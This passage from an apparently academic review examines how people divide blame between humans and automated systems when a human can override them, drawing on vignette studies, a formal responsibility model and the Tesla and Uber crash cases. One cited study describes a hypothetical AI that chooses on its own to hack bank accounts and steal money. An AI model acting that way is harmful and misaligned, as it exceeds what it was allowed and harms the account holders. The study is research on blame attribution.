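Participants in Studies 1 and 2 rated how competent Hank was at driving, but in the machine-human car he isn't driving. A good driver can still be bad at Hank's job, if he has one, which is to notice when the machine is about to make a mistake, take over in time without causing a new problem, and leave the machine alone when it is right.

The better the machine gets, the more it matters that its supervisor leaves it alone when it is right. Suppose a robocar deals with 100,000 traffic situations and gets ten of them wrong. A supervisor who catches eight of the ten sounds excellent, but if they also override the car in one of every 1,000 situations it is handling correctly, they will make about 100 unnecessary overrides. Most of these would probably do no harm, but any of them could. If the software improves until it makes only one mistake in 100,000 situations,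 an equally skilled supervisor will still make about 100 unnecessary overrides, but at most one useful one.

A single crash is therefore weak evidence of how good a supervisor is. Participants who read about a missed intervention knew that Hank had let one mistake through, but not how many he had caught before or how often he interfered for no reason. When asked about his driving, they had little evidence except the licence and the crash. If the question had been about supervising, they might have rated him much lower after a missed intervention, because he had just failed at it. The similar ratings for Hank and the machine may therefore not extend to supervising.

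### An experiment to settle the question

A suitable experiment would describe one robocar, with the same software and the same passenger, Hank, and vary only the override. A third of the participants would read that Hank has no controls; a third that he can override the car, with no reason given; and a third that he can override it because the law requires an override in every car. A legally required override is not evidence of how much the maker trusts its software. If the car's competence rating fell when the override was unexplained but not when the law required it, participants would be judging the car by the maker's choice to include an override. If the rating fell in both cases, they would be reacting to the override itself.

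Before reading about any incident, participants would rate how competent Hank and the machine are at driving, how good Hank would be at supervising, and how competent the company is. They would then read that a man is walking in the road ahead. Half would read that the car stops in time, and half that the software fails to recognise him and the car hits him. The brakes should work in every version, so that the failure is in the software rather than the hardware.

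In every version, Hank would be looking out of the side window, and the story would make clear that he has no duty to watch the road. No version would mention him making a decision, though some participants would still wonder why he didn't use the override. All participants would then give the same ratings again.

People who are asked twice may stick to their first answer to seem consistent. The researchers could check for this by having additional groups give ratings only after the incident.

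If the effect is about as small as the difference Franklin and colleagues found, a study would need roughly 270 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Three kinds of car and two outcomes make six groups, or about 1,600 people, which is fewer than took part in Study 5. The additional groups would double that number. Testing whether an override changes how far ratings fall after a crash would take even more people, because a difference between two differences is harder to measure.

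A non-significant difference wouldn't by itself show that an override has no effect on perceived competence. To show that, the researchers would have to decide in advance which differences are too small to matter, perhaps anything under five points out of 100, and then check that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that range.

Participants should also rate blame, but only at the end, so that the question doesn't influence their competence ratings. If the override made them blame Hank much more but didn't change their opinion of his driving or supervising, the extra blame would not come from a lower opinion of his skill. If his supervising rating fell as his blame rose, some of the extra blame might come from thinking he is bad at supervising, even though nobody in the story had given him that job.

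## Why an override option moves blame towards the human

Observers rate Hank and the machine about equally competent, so a low opinion of his driving can't explain why they blame him more. Researchers have suggested that observers may instead think the human could have prevented the crash, think the human caused it, expect a supervisor to step in, or see only the human as free to choose.

In Study 2, Hank's blame more than doubled when he had an override and didn't use it, while the machine's blame fell by 16 points even though it made the same mistake. A full explanation has to cover both changes. Observers' belief that Hank could have saved the man explains his extra blame well, but it gives them no reason to blame the machine less.

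### Preventing the crash and causing it

In their 454-person study of a fully automated car that injures a child, Arnestad and colleagues also tested why a manual mode increases blame. They measured a belief based on counterfactual thinking, which means imagining how events would have gone if somebody had acted differently. They also measured perceived causation, the belief that the human caused the accident. Dinerstein explains the two with the example of a drunk driver. Perceived causation is the belief that the driver caused the crash by getting behind the wheel, while counterfactual thinking is imagining what would have happened if the driver had called a ride instead.

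A manual mode strengthened both beliefs, and people who held either belief more strongly also blamed the human more. Dinerstein gives the direction of these links but no coefficients, so his summary doesn't show which belief matters more or how much of the extra blame they account for together.

Counterfactual thinking may explain why participants blamed the human even when the AI was the better driver. Arnestad and colleagues suggest that participants thought the human could have done better at that particular moment. Even an AI that makes fewer mistakes than people makes some, and the story describes one. Letting the AI drive was sensible beforehand, but a human might have braked in time on this trip. Observers who imagine that are judging the decision by a single trip rather than by the AI's average performance.

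The two beliefs may also be parts of one process. In Stanford HAI's *Humans Use Counterfactuals to Reason About Causality. Can AI?*, Tobias Gerstenberg argues that people judge causes by imagining what would have happened without them. He and his colleagues built a computer model of this process that can predict how likely people are to hold a billiard ball or a computer game character causally responsible. An observer who reasons this way about Hank would imagine that the man would have survived if Hank had overridden the machine, and conclude that Hank's inaction helped to cause the death.

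Arnestad and colleagues treated the two beliefs as mediators, steps through which a manual mode might lead to more blame. They could randomly assign the manual mode but not the beliefs, so the link between belief and blame is correlational. Participants who were already angry with the human may have looked for things the human should have done.

Perceived causation is also very close to blame, which it is meant to explain. In the Hank experiments, participants' ratings of blame and of causing the death did not differ significantly. If people treat the two questions as nearly the same, one answer will predict the other without explaining it. An experiment that changed participants' beliefs about causation would be better evidence, for example by telling some of them that the child ran out too late for any human to have stopped.

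People can blame one party more than another even when they think the harm depended about equally on both. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked people in Britain and the United States about an AI system that steals money by hacking bank accounts. In one version, a user orders it to do this. Participants thought the theft would have been about as unlikely without the user as without the AI, but they gave the user 86.7 points of blame and the AI 47.4.

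### A formal model of the missed intervention

The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern modelled counterfactual thinking mathematically in their 2004 article *Responsibility and Blame*. Awad and colleagues cite it among the work that led them to consider whether observers would put more blame on the driver with the last chance to act. But the model treats both drivers alike in a missed intervention.

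The model represents a situation as a set of variables, such as whether a driver swerves, and equations that determine the outcome. An action's degree of responsibility is 0 if it isn't a cause of the outcome and 1/(k + 1) if it is, where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that action alone.

For example, if a candidate wins a vote 11–0, no single voter could have changed the result. Five of the others would have to switch sides, making it 6–5, before one voter's choice became decisive. So k is 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate had won 6–5, k would be 0 for each of the six who voted for the winner, and each would have a degree of responsibility of 1.

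Now take the machine-human car. Let M be 1 if the machine swerves and 0 if it doesn't, and let H be 1 if Hank overrides it and swerves, and 0 if he doesn't. The car swerves if either of them decides to. In the missed intervention the man is in the car's own lane, so he dies only if neither swerves:

death = (1 − M) × (1 − H)

Both M and H are 0, so death equals 1. Changing either one alone to 1 saves the man. Nothing else has to change first, so k is 0 for both drivers and each has a degree of responsibility of 1. Each failure is a full cause, and the degrees don't have to add up to 1.

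Without an override, the equation no longer includes H and becomes death = 1 − M. The machine still has a degree of 1, but Hank now has 0. In the bad intervention, the man is in the other lane and dies if either driver swerves. Only Hank swerves, so he has a degree of 1 and the machine, which correctly stayed in its lane, has 0. The next table compares these degrees with the blame ratings from Study 2.

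| What happened | Hank, in the model | Hank's blame | Machine, in the model | Machine's blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully automated car stays in lane and kills the man | 0 | 32.6 | 1 | 75.6 |
| Machine-human car, missed intervention | 1 | 70.2 | 1 | 59.5 |
| Machine-human car, bad intervention | 1 | 83.1 | 0 | 22.1 |

The model correctly predicts that an override raises Hank's blame. It also explains the rise in total blame, because adding a second full cause does not reduce the first. But it gives the machine a 1 in both top rows, so it cannot explain why participants blamed the machine less when Hank could override it. The model also does not distinguish humans from machines, so it gives the same result for two programs as for a program and Hank.

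Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility an agent could expect to have, given what the agent believed before acting. Suppose Hank believes that an override has a 0.3 probability of working. His failure to use it has a degree of responsibility of 1 if it would have worked and 0 if the man would have died anyway, so his degree of blame is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3. The machine's degree of blame is still 1, provided that it could have swerved in time and its data gave no reason to doubt that swerving would work. The supervisor in the town had one second to brake, so the probability that braking would work is close to 0, and so is the supervisor's degree of blame.

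This neatly expresses the excuse that it was too late, though "blame" here means only an expected causal contribution, not moral criticism. Observers don't seem to reason this way about Robyn, the distracted driver in the study by Beckers and colleagues. Participants rated Robyn less able to take over when distracted, which should lower the degree of blame for not taking over, but they rated Robyn more responsible.

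Adding Robyn's earlier decision to read the news helps less than one might expect. If Robyn had kept watching, the crash might not have happened, so that decision could have a high degree of responsibility. But the degree of blame averages over everything that might have happened, and it would be small because an emergency in the next few minutes was unlikely when Robyn made the decision. Observers who condemn Robyn for reading are probably judging with hindsight or applying a rule that supervisors must watch the road, neither of which the model includes.

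### The supervisor's duty

People commonly blame someone for not doing something that was their job. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) define the secondary driver as the one whose job is to monitor the primary driver and step in after an error. On this account, a human who is given an override is also given the job of stepping in when the car makes an error, so people blame them if they don't.

This would explain why participants held Kate, the test driver, more responsible when her company required oversight, and why Leichtmann and colleagues found that blame depends partly on perceived obligation.

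A 2026 conference abstract, *In the loop, out of sync*, reports an experiment on medical triage. In the scenario, a hospital's AI system wrongly classes a patient as low priority, and the patient dies. The 260 participants read one of three versions, in which a nurse had to authorise the system's decisions, could intervene when necessary, or had no control once the system was running. They rated the nurse at least 1.39 standard deviations more responsible in the two versions with oversight than in the one without, which is a very large effect. Their ratings were almost the same whether she had to authorise each decision or could intervene when necessary.

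The AI's rating was practically the same in all three versions, as the structural model predicts. In Study 2, by contrast, the machine's blame fell. Triage and driving differ in many ways, but the result suggests that observers can blame a supervisor more without blaming the machine less.

A follow-up with 520 people varied how well the hospital had set up the system. In some versions, the system responded to the reasons that the people in charge would consider decisive, and somebody understood its abilities and limits. In others, it failed these conditions. Participants assigned more responsibility to the hospital's IT staff and board when the system failed the conditions, but this made no detectable difference to how responsible they held the nurse. They seem to have judged her by her place in the procedure rather than by how well the system was designed.

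That fits the prevention account as well as the duty account, because in both versions with oversight the nurse could have stopped the mistake and had a duty to do so. Separating the two accounts would require a story in which somebody can intervene but has no duty to.

Hank was not assigned the job of correcting the car, yet he received 70 points. A person with an override can therefore attract a lot of blame without being assigned the job of using it. Observers may still think Hank had a moral duty, since most people would say that anyone who can save a life by steering into an empty lane ought to do it. They may also infer from the override that correcting the car was his job. Awad and colleagues make this inference when they write that correcting the machine in such a car is always the human's job, though this is not in their story.

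None of this explains very well why an override option reduces the machine's blame. Hank is supposed to catch the machine's mistakes, but the machine is still supposed to avoid making them. John, the human whom Hank can override in the DuoCar, received 73.5 points of blame in Study 1, close to the 75.7 that Hank received in Study 2 for driving alone. This is evidence against the explanation that observers think a driver with a supervisor has a smaller duty of care, as a learner has beside an instructor.

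### Who seems free to choose

Another view is that observers see the machine as doing what it was built to do and only the human as really making a choice. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* with a story about a bank employee who processes loan applications with either an AI system or a colleague. An audit then finds the team responsible for a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, but doesn't establish which of the two made it.

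The 1,801 participants in the four studies rated responsibility on sliders that ran from one team member to the other. A score of 50 means both were equally responsible, and a higher score means the employee was more responsible.

| Study | Who the employee is | Beside a colleague | Beside an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The participant | 40.8 | 47.8 |
| 2, serious harm | Somebody else | 51.4 | 64.6 |
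| 2, minor harm | Somebody else | 53.8 | 65.0 |
| 3 | The participant | 48.5 | 58.9 |
| 4 | The participant | 45.3 | 55.6 |
| 4 | Somebody else | 55.1 | 64.1 |

(For serious harm beside an AI, the paper also gives 65.6 in one place, but its statistical tests fit 64.6.)

In every comparison, participants put more responsibility on an employee paired with an AI than on one paired with a colleague. Nyilasy and colleagues find this striking in the studies where the participant is the employee, because people usually try to shift blame away from themselves. Participants in Study 1 who were paired with an AI still put slightly more than half of the responsibility on it, but they shifted less blame to the AI than participants shifted to a colleague.

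To find out why, the researchers asked participants in Study 2 which team member had more autonomy, meaning freedom to act independently. Working beside an AI raised the employee's autonomy score by 17.6 points. Among participants with the same kind of team, each extra point of autonomy was associated with 0.30 points more responsibility. Multiplying these two figures gives the indirect effect, which is the part of the total effect that passes through autonomy. It was 5.3 points in the published analysis (95 per cent confidence interval 3.1 to 7.9). The total effect was 12.2 points, so autonomy doesn't account for the remaining 6.8.

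This does not prove that autonomy causes 44 per cent of the effect. The researchers randomly assigned the partner, but not participants' opinions of its autonomy, which participants rated only after assigning responsibility. Some may have blamed the employee first and then described the employee as the one in charge. Both ratings also used sliders between the same two parties, so anybody who habitually favoured one end would have made the ratings look related.

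A mediation analysis is better at weakening an explanation than at proving one. Study 3 tested whether having an AI partner threatens people's sense of their own worth, leading them to take responsibility to restore it. Participants with an AI partner did not feel significantly more threatened, and those who did feel threatened took *less* responsibility, so feeling threatened is unlikely to explain why people take responsibility. The explanation based on autonomy could also have failed its test, but it passed.

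Carro and Lagnado also varied how much the AI decided for itself. In one version, the user orders the AI to hack. In another, the user asks only for money and the AI chooses to hack. In a third, the AI sets the goal as well.

| Who decides | User's blame | AI's blame |
|---|---|---|
| The user sets the goal and the method | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| The user sets the goal, the AI chooses the method | 49.7 | 73.7 |
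| The AI sets the goal and chooses the method | 49.4 | 73.2 |

Letting the AI choose the method moved most of the blame onto it, as expected under the autonomy account. Letting it choose the goal as well did not shift the blame further, even though this gave it much more autonomy. The first comparison is also confounded, because ordering a bank robbery is much worse than asking for money, and some of the shift in blame must reflect that difference.

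The autonomy account has an advantage over the structural model because it could explain both changes in blame. In a fully automated car, the machine's decision is final. Once Hank has an override, the decision stands only if he allows it. He therefore seems freer and the machine less free, which should raise his blame and lower the machine's.

One difficulty is that participants in Study 2 blamed a machine driving alone as much as they blamed Hank driving alone. If they thought software incapable of real choice, they should have blamed the machine less. The machine must therefore seem constrained only when there is a human to compare it with.

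An override constrains a human driver just as much as a machine. Hank can reverse John's decision just as he can reverse the machine's, but sharing control hardly lowered John's blame. Two programs sharing a car got about 68 points of blame each, compared with 75.6 for one driving alone, though those figures come from different studies. Sharing control seems to reduce a machine's blame a little when its partner is another machine and more when it is a human.

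One possible explanation comes from legal philosophy. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that people prefer to explain a harm by a voluntary human act, where there is one, and treat physical events as background. In their preprint, Awad and colleagues called it surprising, given this idea, that participants blamed machines so much. In the published paper, they said the human's greater blame accords with it. The two readings are compatible if observers blame a machine fully when no human decision could explain the harm, and treat the machine partly as background when one could.

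Carro and Lagnado have some evidence for this preference. When they swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and the human did the hacking, participants rated the human as more of a cause than an AI that had done the same thing. But when they added the AI's developer to the story, participants rated the developer as highly causal and the user as less causal than before, while the AI's rating did not fall. It should have fallen if any human in the chain drew blame away from the AI. A human may draw blame away only if they could have corrected the AI at the time, which the developer could not.

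### Whether the human's blame rises beside a machine

The bank studies seem to contradict the Hank studies. Nyilasy and colleagues say that people hold a human more responsible when the human works with an AI than with another human. In Study 1 of the Hank experiments, the human's rating was about the same whether the partner was a human or a machine, and the difference came from the machine's lower score.

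The simplest way to reconcile them is by the scales they used. On a slider between two parties, every point the AI loses goes to the human. A participant who blames the employee equally in both teams, but blames the AI less than a human colleague, has to move the slider towards the employee. In the Hank experiments, participants rated each driver separately, so the machine could lose blame without anyone gaining it. Converting those ratings into shares shows how much difference this makes.

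| Human driver judged | Partner | Human's rating | Partner's rating | Human's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | Human | 73.5 | 74.0 | 50% |
| Primary | Machine | 77.7 | 53.5 | 59% |
| Secondary | Human | 74.0 | 73.5 | 50% |
| Secondary | Machine | 72.7 | 57.2 | 56% |

The human's share of the blame rose by nine points for a primary driver and six for a secondary one, compared with 7 to 13 points in the bank studies. Yet when paired with a machine, the secondary driver's own rating fell slightly and the primary driver's rose by only four points. These shares are calculated from average ratings, and participants who had to divide the blame might have answered differently. Still, they show that a single slider can produce the bank result even if no one blames the human more.

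Another difference is that readers know both drivers in Hank's story made the wrong decision, but don't know who made the mistake in the bank story. Their answers about the bank employee may therefore partly be guesses about what happened. Someone who assumes that the AI followed its instructions will suspect that the employee gave it bad ones, and so will hold an employee working with an AI more responsible, whichever scale the researchers used.

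Running the bank story with separate ratings would help to settle this. If the employee's rating stayed the same and the AI's was lower than a colleague's, the slider would explain most of the conflict. If the employee's rating rose, the researchers could add a version in which the audit finds that both team members overlooked the same error. If the rise disappeared in that version, it would have come from guessing. The scale made little difference in the study by Zhai and colleagues, but they compared passengers with one another and did not test whose score had changed.

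Neither version of the bank story mentions an override. Nyilasy and colleagues assume that people see the human as the one who can question or override the AI, and they suggest varying this in future research. Their results are therefore only indirect evidence about an override option, because they concern working beside a machine, which such an option usually involves.

### Whether the machine seems to have a mind

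Alternatively, observers might blame the machine less because they doubt that it has a mind. Blame normally presupposes someone who can plan, understand and intend, so a machine without these abilities would be a less suitable target than an available human.

Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, tested the link between perceived mind and blame with stories based on real incidents, such as software that labelled photographs of Black people as gorillas. In the first study, 180 participants rated how capable the AI was of things like planning and feeling. They then divided responsibility among four parties, giving on average 8 per cent to the AI, 40 to the programmer, 35 to the company and 17 to the government. Each extra point of perceived mind, on a seven-point scale, was associated with 3.8 percentage points more responsibility for the AI and 3.0 points less for the company.

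These are correlations, and because the shares of blame had to add up to 100, a larger share for the AI meant a smaller share for someone else. Joo therefore varied the AI's apparent mind in two further studies. One described a system for distributing vaccines as a tall 30-year-old man who likes hiking and has a dog. People again blamed an AI more when it seemed to have a mind.

In their fourth study, Nyilasy and colleagues found that participants attributed less mind to the AI than to a human colleague, with average ratings of about 3.6 out of 7 for the AI and 4.6 to 5.0 for the human. But these ratings did not significantly predict how participants divided responsibility. The researchers conclude that autonomy, rather than perceived mind, affects how people assign responsibility.

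That conclusion is too strong. One study measured autonomy and another measured mind, so the two explanations were never tested on the same responses. Participants also rated autonomy on a slider between the two team members, just as they had rated responsibility, but rated the partner's mind on its own. The matching format made a link between autonomy and responsibility more likely to appear.

Joo's results needn't conflict with those of Nyilasy and colleagues. Joo asked whether people blame an AI more when it seems to have more of a mind, in stories with no human working beside it. Nyilasy and colleagues asked whether perceived mind explains the difference between an AI partner and a human one. Perceived mind could affect how much people blame an AI without explaining much of that difference. Many people may also see such systems as something between tools and human agents, as Longin suggested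 of AI assistants in PsyPost's *Held responsible yet mere tools*.

Mind perception has a more basic problem explaining the effect of the override option. The software in the machine-human car is the same as in the fully automated one, and letting Hank override it doesn't make it any less able to plan or understand. If observers blamed the machine according to its mind alone, its rating should have stayed at about 75. The software might still seem more mindless when compared with a human. Awad and colleagues leave open whether people see an AI driver as a physical cause, an agent or something in between, and they recommend studying the mental properties people attribute to it when it drives alone and when it shares control.

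## How courts and traffic law treat the person who could have taken over

Survey participants can blame software, but a court can't convict it of a crime or order it to pay damages. Responsibility for the software's part in a crash therefore has to fall on a company, on the person who was supposed to supervise the software, or on nobody. In three crashes in the United States, the person at the wheel could have taken over, had a duty to watch the road, and wasn't watching it. Officials and jurors held that person more responsible than the company, but because all three conditions were present in every case, the cases don't show how much the ability to take over affected those judgements.

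Before any crash happens, traffic law defines what the person at the wheel must do while the automation is on. Different duties can change who is prosecuted, even when the car, the controls and the mistake are the same.

### The Tesla driver in Florida

On 7 May 2016, Joshua Brown was travelling along a highway near Williston, Florida, with Autopilot steering his Tesla Model S and controlling its speed. A truck coming the other way turned left across his lanes. Neither Brown nor the car braked, and the car went under the trailer at 74 mph, killing him.

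The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) recovered the car's data. Its report, *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), says that Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip and that the car detected Brown's hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time. The car showed him seven visual warnings and sounded six chimes. Touching the wheel reset the warnings, so he could continue this way indefinitely. He last used the controls almost two minutes before the crash, when he set the speed to 74 mph where the limit was 65.

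Brown probably had time to act, unlike the supervisor in the town, who had one second. The truck driver could see 1,132 feet along the road, which a car at 74 mph covers in 10.4 seconds, and the investigators concluded that either driver could have prevented the crash.

The software didn't malfunction in the ordinary sense, because its emergency braking was designed for vehicles ahead in the same lane and couldn't reliably detect one crossing the road. NHTSA (2017), the federal road safety regulator, investigated about 44,000 Teslas and closed its own investigation after finding no design defect in these systems. A Level 2 car has a human supervisor partly to deal with what its software can't handle.

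Police cited the truck driver. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with Brown's inattention, which it attributed to overreliance on the automation. It listed Autopilot's design as a contributing factor because the design let Brown stop paying attention for long periods and use the system on roads it wasn't meant for. Tesla's manual restricted automated steering to highways with entry and exit ramps, but the software didn't enforce this. Robert Sumwalt, who chaired the board, said Tesla's system gave Brown far too much freedom to turn his attention elsewhere, Good Morning America reported.

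The override matters here only because it made Brown's inattention a possible cause of the crash, which it couldn't have been if he had been a passenger without a brake pedal. The investigators criticised what he did during 37 minutes of automation and what Tesla let him do. Tesla apparently accepted the second criticism, because within five months it had shortened the time allowed without hands on the wheel and made the automated steering lock drivers out after three warnings.

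The NTSB determines the causes of accidents to prevent further ones, not to assign blame, and federal law bars its reports from evidence in lawsuits for damages. "Probable cause" is a judgement of causal responsibility, so comparing it with survey participants' blame ratings would confuse causation with blame.

### The Uber operator in Tempe

Two years later, on the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was supposed to drive itself along a fixed test route while Rafaela Vasquez, a paid operator, supervised it from behind the wheel.

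The timing, from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), was as follows:

| Time before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | Approaching at about 45 mph | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 seconds | Detects Herzberg, but never correctly predicts her path | Looking down |
| 1.2 seconds | Determines that a collision is imminent, but does not brake hard | Looking down |
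| About 1 second | Still does not brake hard | Looks up |
| 0.02 seconds | Travelling at 39 mph | Begins to steer left |

The car didn't brake hard at 1.2 seconds because Uber had designed it to do so only when braking could avoid a collision completely. If braking could only make a collision less severe, Uber left the response to the operator. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in collision warning and automatic braking.

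At around 40 mph, a car covers some 70 feet in 1.2 seconds, so an operator who started to react with only that much time left could have done very little. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article from the *Arizona State Law Journal*, asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly. It isn't, but Vasquez's job was to watch the road the whole time so that she wouldn't need to respond instantly. The investigators found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least hit her less hard. Vasquez's best excuse, that she had too little time to react, therefore depends on what she was doing in the five seconds before the last one.

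The NTSB concluded that the backup driver's personal phone, which was streaming a television show, had distracted her throughout the trip. Her lawyers said the show was playing on the passenger seat while she looked at Uber's messaging program on a work phone, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). In both accounts she wasn't watching the road, though an employee reading work messages might get more sympathy than one watching television.

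The board named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automation as the probable cause, but its findings about Uber were much longer. The company had removed the second person from each car, which gave the remaining operator more to do and nobody to keep them alert. It rarely checked its recordings of operators and had no adequate plan for automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. The board called Vasquez's distraction a typical effect of this complacency. In Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019), Sumwalt describes the collision as the last link in a long chain of the organisation's decisions.

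Only the operator faced criminal charges. In March 2019 a county prosecutor, Polk (2019), found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, in a one-page letter that gave no further reasons. She also thought that the video of the crash probably misrepresented what the operator could have seen, and recommended an expert analysis. Prosecutors charged Vasquez, the operator, with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer had argued that Uber should share the blame, because an operator left alone in the car would eventually miss something. The prosecutor in her case replied that she "had one job and one job only".

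Fortune (2019) reported that Uber settled with Herzberg's family and ended its testing in Arizona. The company faced these consequences for the death, but it was not convicted.

Vasquez is often treated as the standard example of a moral crumple zone, a person blamed for harm they had little power to prevent. The criminal case fits this description better than the investigators' findings do. Prosecutors charged her and not the company whose decisions had made her lapse more likely, but the investigators thought she could probably have prevented the harm.

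The safety driver was in the Uber car only to override it if necessary, so her ability to do so clearly mattered to the charge. But her conviction doesn't measure how much people blamed her, because no jury compared her responsibility with Uber's. The conviction came from a plea bargain, in which both sides give something up to avoid the risk of a trial.

### Benavides v. Tesla

A jury in Miami did make that comparison in August 2025. On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

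Much of Tesla's defence rested on the fact that McGee had his foot on the accelerator. In a Tesla, pressing the accelerator overrides the automatic speed control but leaves the automated steering on. The NTSB had described the same arrangement in Brown's car, where the driver could speed up with the pedal and cruise control would resume when he released it. Autopilot can therefore be on and partly overridden at the same time.

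McGee overrode the speed control and also failed to stop the car, and he doesn't seem to have thought he was correcting anything. He testified that he expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. His conduct therefore doesn't fit what the experiments call a missed intervention or a bad one.

Tesla argued that McGee was solely at fault because he was speeding, distracted and overriding Autopilot with the accelerator, according to Straight Arrow News' *Jury finds Tesla partially liable in deadly Autopilot crash*. On this view, Autopilot wasn't really driving, so it made no mistake. The plaintiffs answered that Tesla had encouraged drivers to trust the system too much. Their lead lawyer told the jury that even the name "Autopilot" was misleading (Michigan Public, 2025).

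Judge Beth Bloom had already let the main claims go to trial. She ruled that McGee's admitted carelessness did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly since he had expected the car to save him. She also ruled that Tesla could not rely on its manual to defeat the failure-to-warn claim, because the manual was on the car's touchscreen and the risks might be hard to find in it (Stempel, 2025, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*). She dismissed two other claims, for a manufacturing defect and negligent misrepresentation.

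The jury assigned 67 per cent of the responsibility to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, Tesla's share of which was $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages, according to Reuters' *Florida jury orders Tesla to pay $243m in 2019 autopilot crash* (2025). McGee wasn't a defendant and pays nothing under the verdict. The plaintiffs had sued him separately and settled (Fortune, 2025).

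Tesla owes $243 million although it bears only a third of the responsibility, and the party with two-thirds owes nothing more. These sums don't measure each party's share of the blame, because only compensation follows the percentages. Punitive damages are a separate punishment for Tesla's own conduct. According to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025), the judge told jurors to consider what Tesla knew about the danger, how bad its misconduct was, and how much money it had. A poorer company might therefore have owed much less for the same behaviour.

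The 67 per cent also differs from a survey blame rating because the jurors had to divide 100 points, whereas most survey participants rated each party separately. The jurors were comparing a driver with a company that had designed, named and sold a product over several years, a history that Hank's robocar lacked. The Indiana Lawyer's *Tesla found partially liable for fatal 2019 crash* describes the verdict as a finding that the technology had enabled McGee to take his eyes off the road and then failed to warn him that the road was ending. The jury's percentages came without reasons, so nobody can tell how many of McGee's 67 points were for the phone, the speed, the pedal or the failure to brake.

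The jury rejected Tesla's main argument. It did not hold the driver solely responsible, even though the driver had the controls and used one of them.

Tesla (2025) asked Bloom to set the verdict aside or reduce it, arguing that McGee was the sole cause of the crash, that compensation should be no more than $69 million, and that the court had wrongly admitted evidence about Elon Musk's statements and other crashes. Tesla also argued that a pre-trial agreement limited punitive damages to three times its own share of the compensation, which would reduce the total to about $172 million. The plaintiffs said the limit was based on all of the compensation, which would leave the punitive damages unchanged. In February 2026 Bloom upheld the verdict in full, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (The Daily Record, *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash*, 2026).

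Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, again blaming McGee's recklessness (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a legal advocacy group, filed a brief supporting Tesla in July. The plaintiffs replied in September that jurors had heard enough to conclude that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). The appeal was undecided in autumn 2026, so the percentages and the damages could change.

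### Why the cases can't confirm the experiments

The human got most of the responsibility in Miami and the only conviction in Tempe, which is consistent with vignette studies in which observers often blame a human supervisor more than the machine. But these cases can't show whether the override option itself raised the blame. The experiments found that effect by comparing otherwise similar cars with and without an override, and the courts had no such comparison.

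More cases wouldn't necessarily fix this. In real traffic, an override nearly always comes with a legal duty to use it, because the manufacturer put the driver there for that purpose. Someone without controls has no such duty, and few lawyers would sue a passenger in a driverless taxi for failing to brake. So courts would hold drivers with an override responsible for far more crashes than passengers without one, even if juries cared only about the duty and not about the option. An experimenter can give Hank an override without the duty, which is why the vignettes are useful despite being so artificial.

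Brown wasn't paying attention to the road, Vasquez was looking down, and McGee was reaching for his phone. People would fault all three for this distraction in an ordinary car. A case against an attentive supervisor who reacted too late would show more about how the option to take over affects blame, but a prosecutor would have little reason to charge that person, so such cases are less likely to reach court.

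Settlements also affect which crashes people hear about. Lawsuits over Tesla crashes often end in dismissal or settlement, and jury trials are rare. If Tesla settles the cases in which its technology looks worst, the remaining verdicts will make drivers look worse than they do in the average crash. If plaintiffs refuse to settle only when their evidence is unusually strong, the verdicts will make drivers look better. Three well-known cases can't show which effect is larger.

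In an earlier trial, by contrast, a California jury cleared Tesla in 2023 in a lawsuit that two passengers brought over a crash that killed their driver, Micah Lee. Tesla argued that Lee had been drinking and that there was no evidence Autopilot was on (Fortune, 2023). If Autopilot was off, the case did not involve supervising automation. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* also notes that Benavides was the first of these trials in which the victim was a third party. Jurors may be more willing to make a company pay when the victim is a bystander.

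The cases aren't independent evidence, since researchers used the first two to frame their experiments. But a single case can disprove a sweeping claim. Benavides, for instance, shows that juries don't always let the manufacturer off when a distracted driver had the controls.

### What the driver has to do at Level 2 and Level 3

Two United Nations regulations set out what carmakers must build before they can sell certain automated systems. They apply in countries that have adopted them, including the members of the European Union, but not in the United States. They are technical rules for approving vehicles, so they define the human's role but leave it to national law to decide who goes to prison or who pays.

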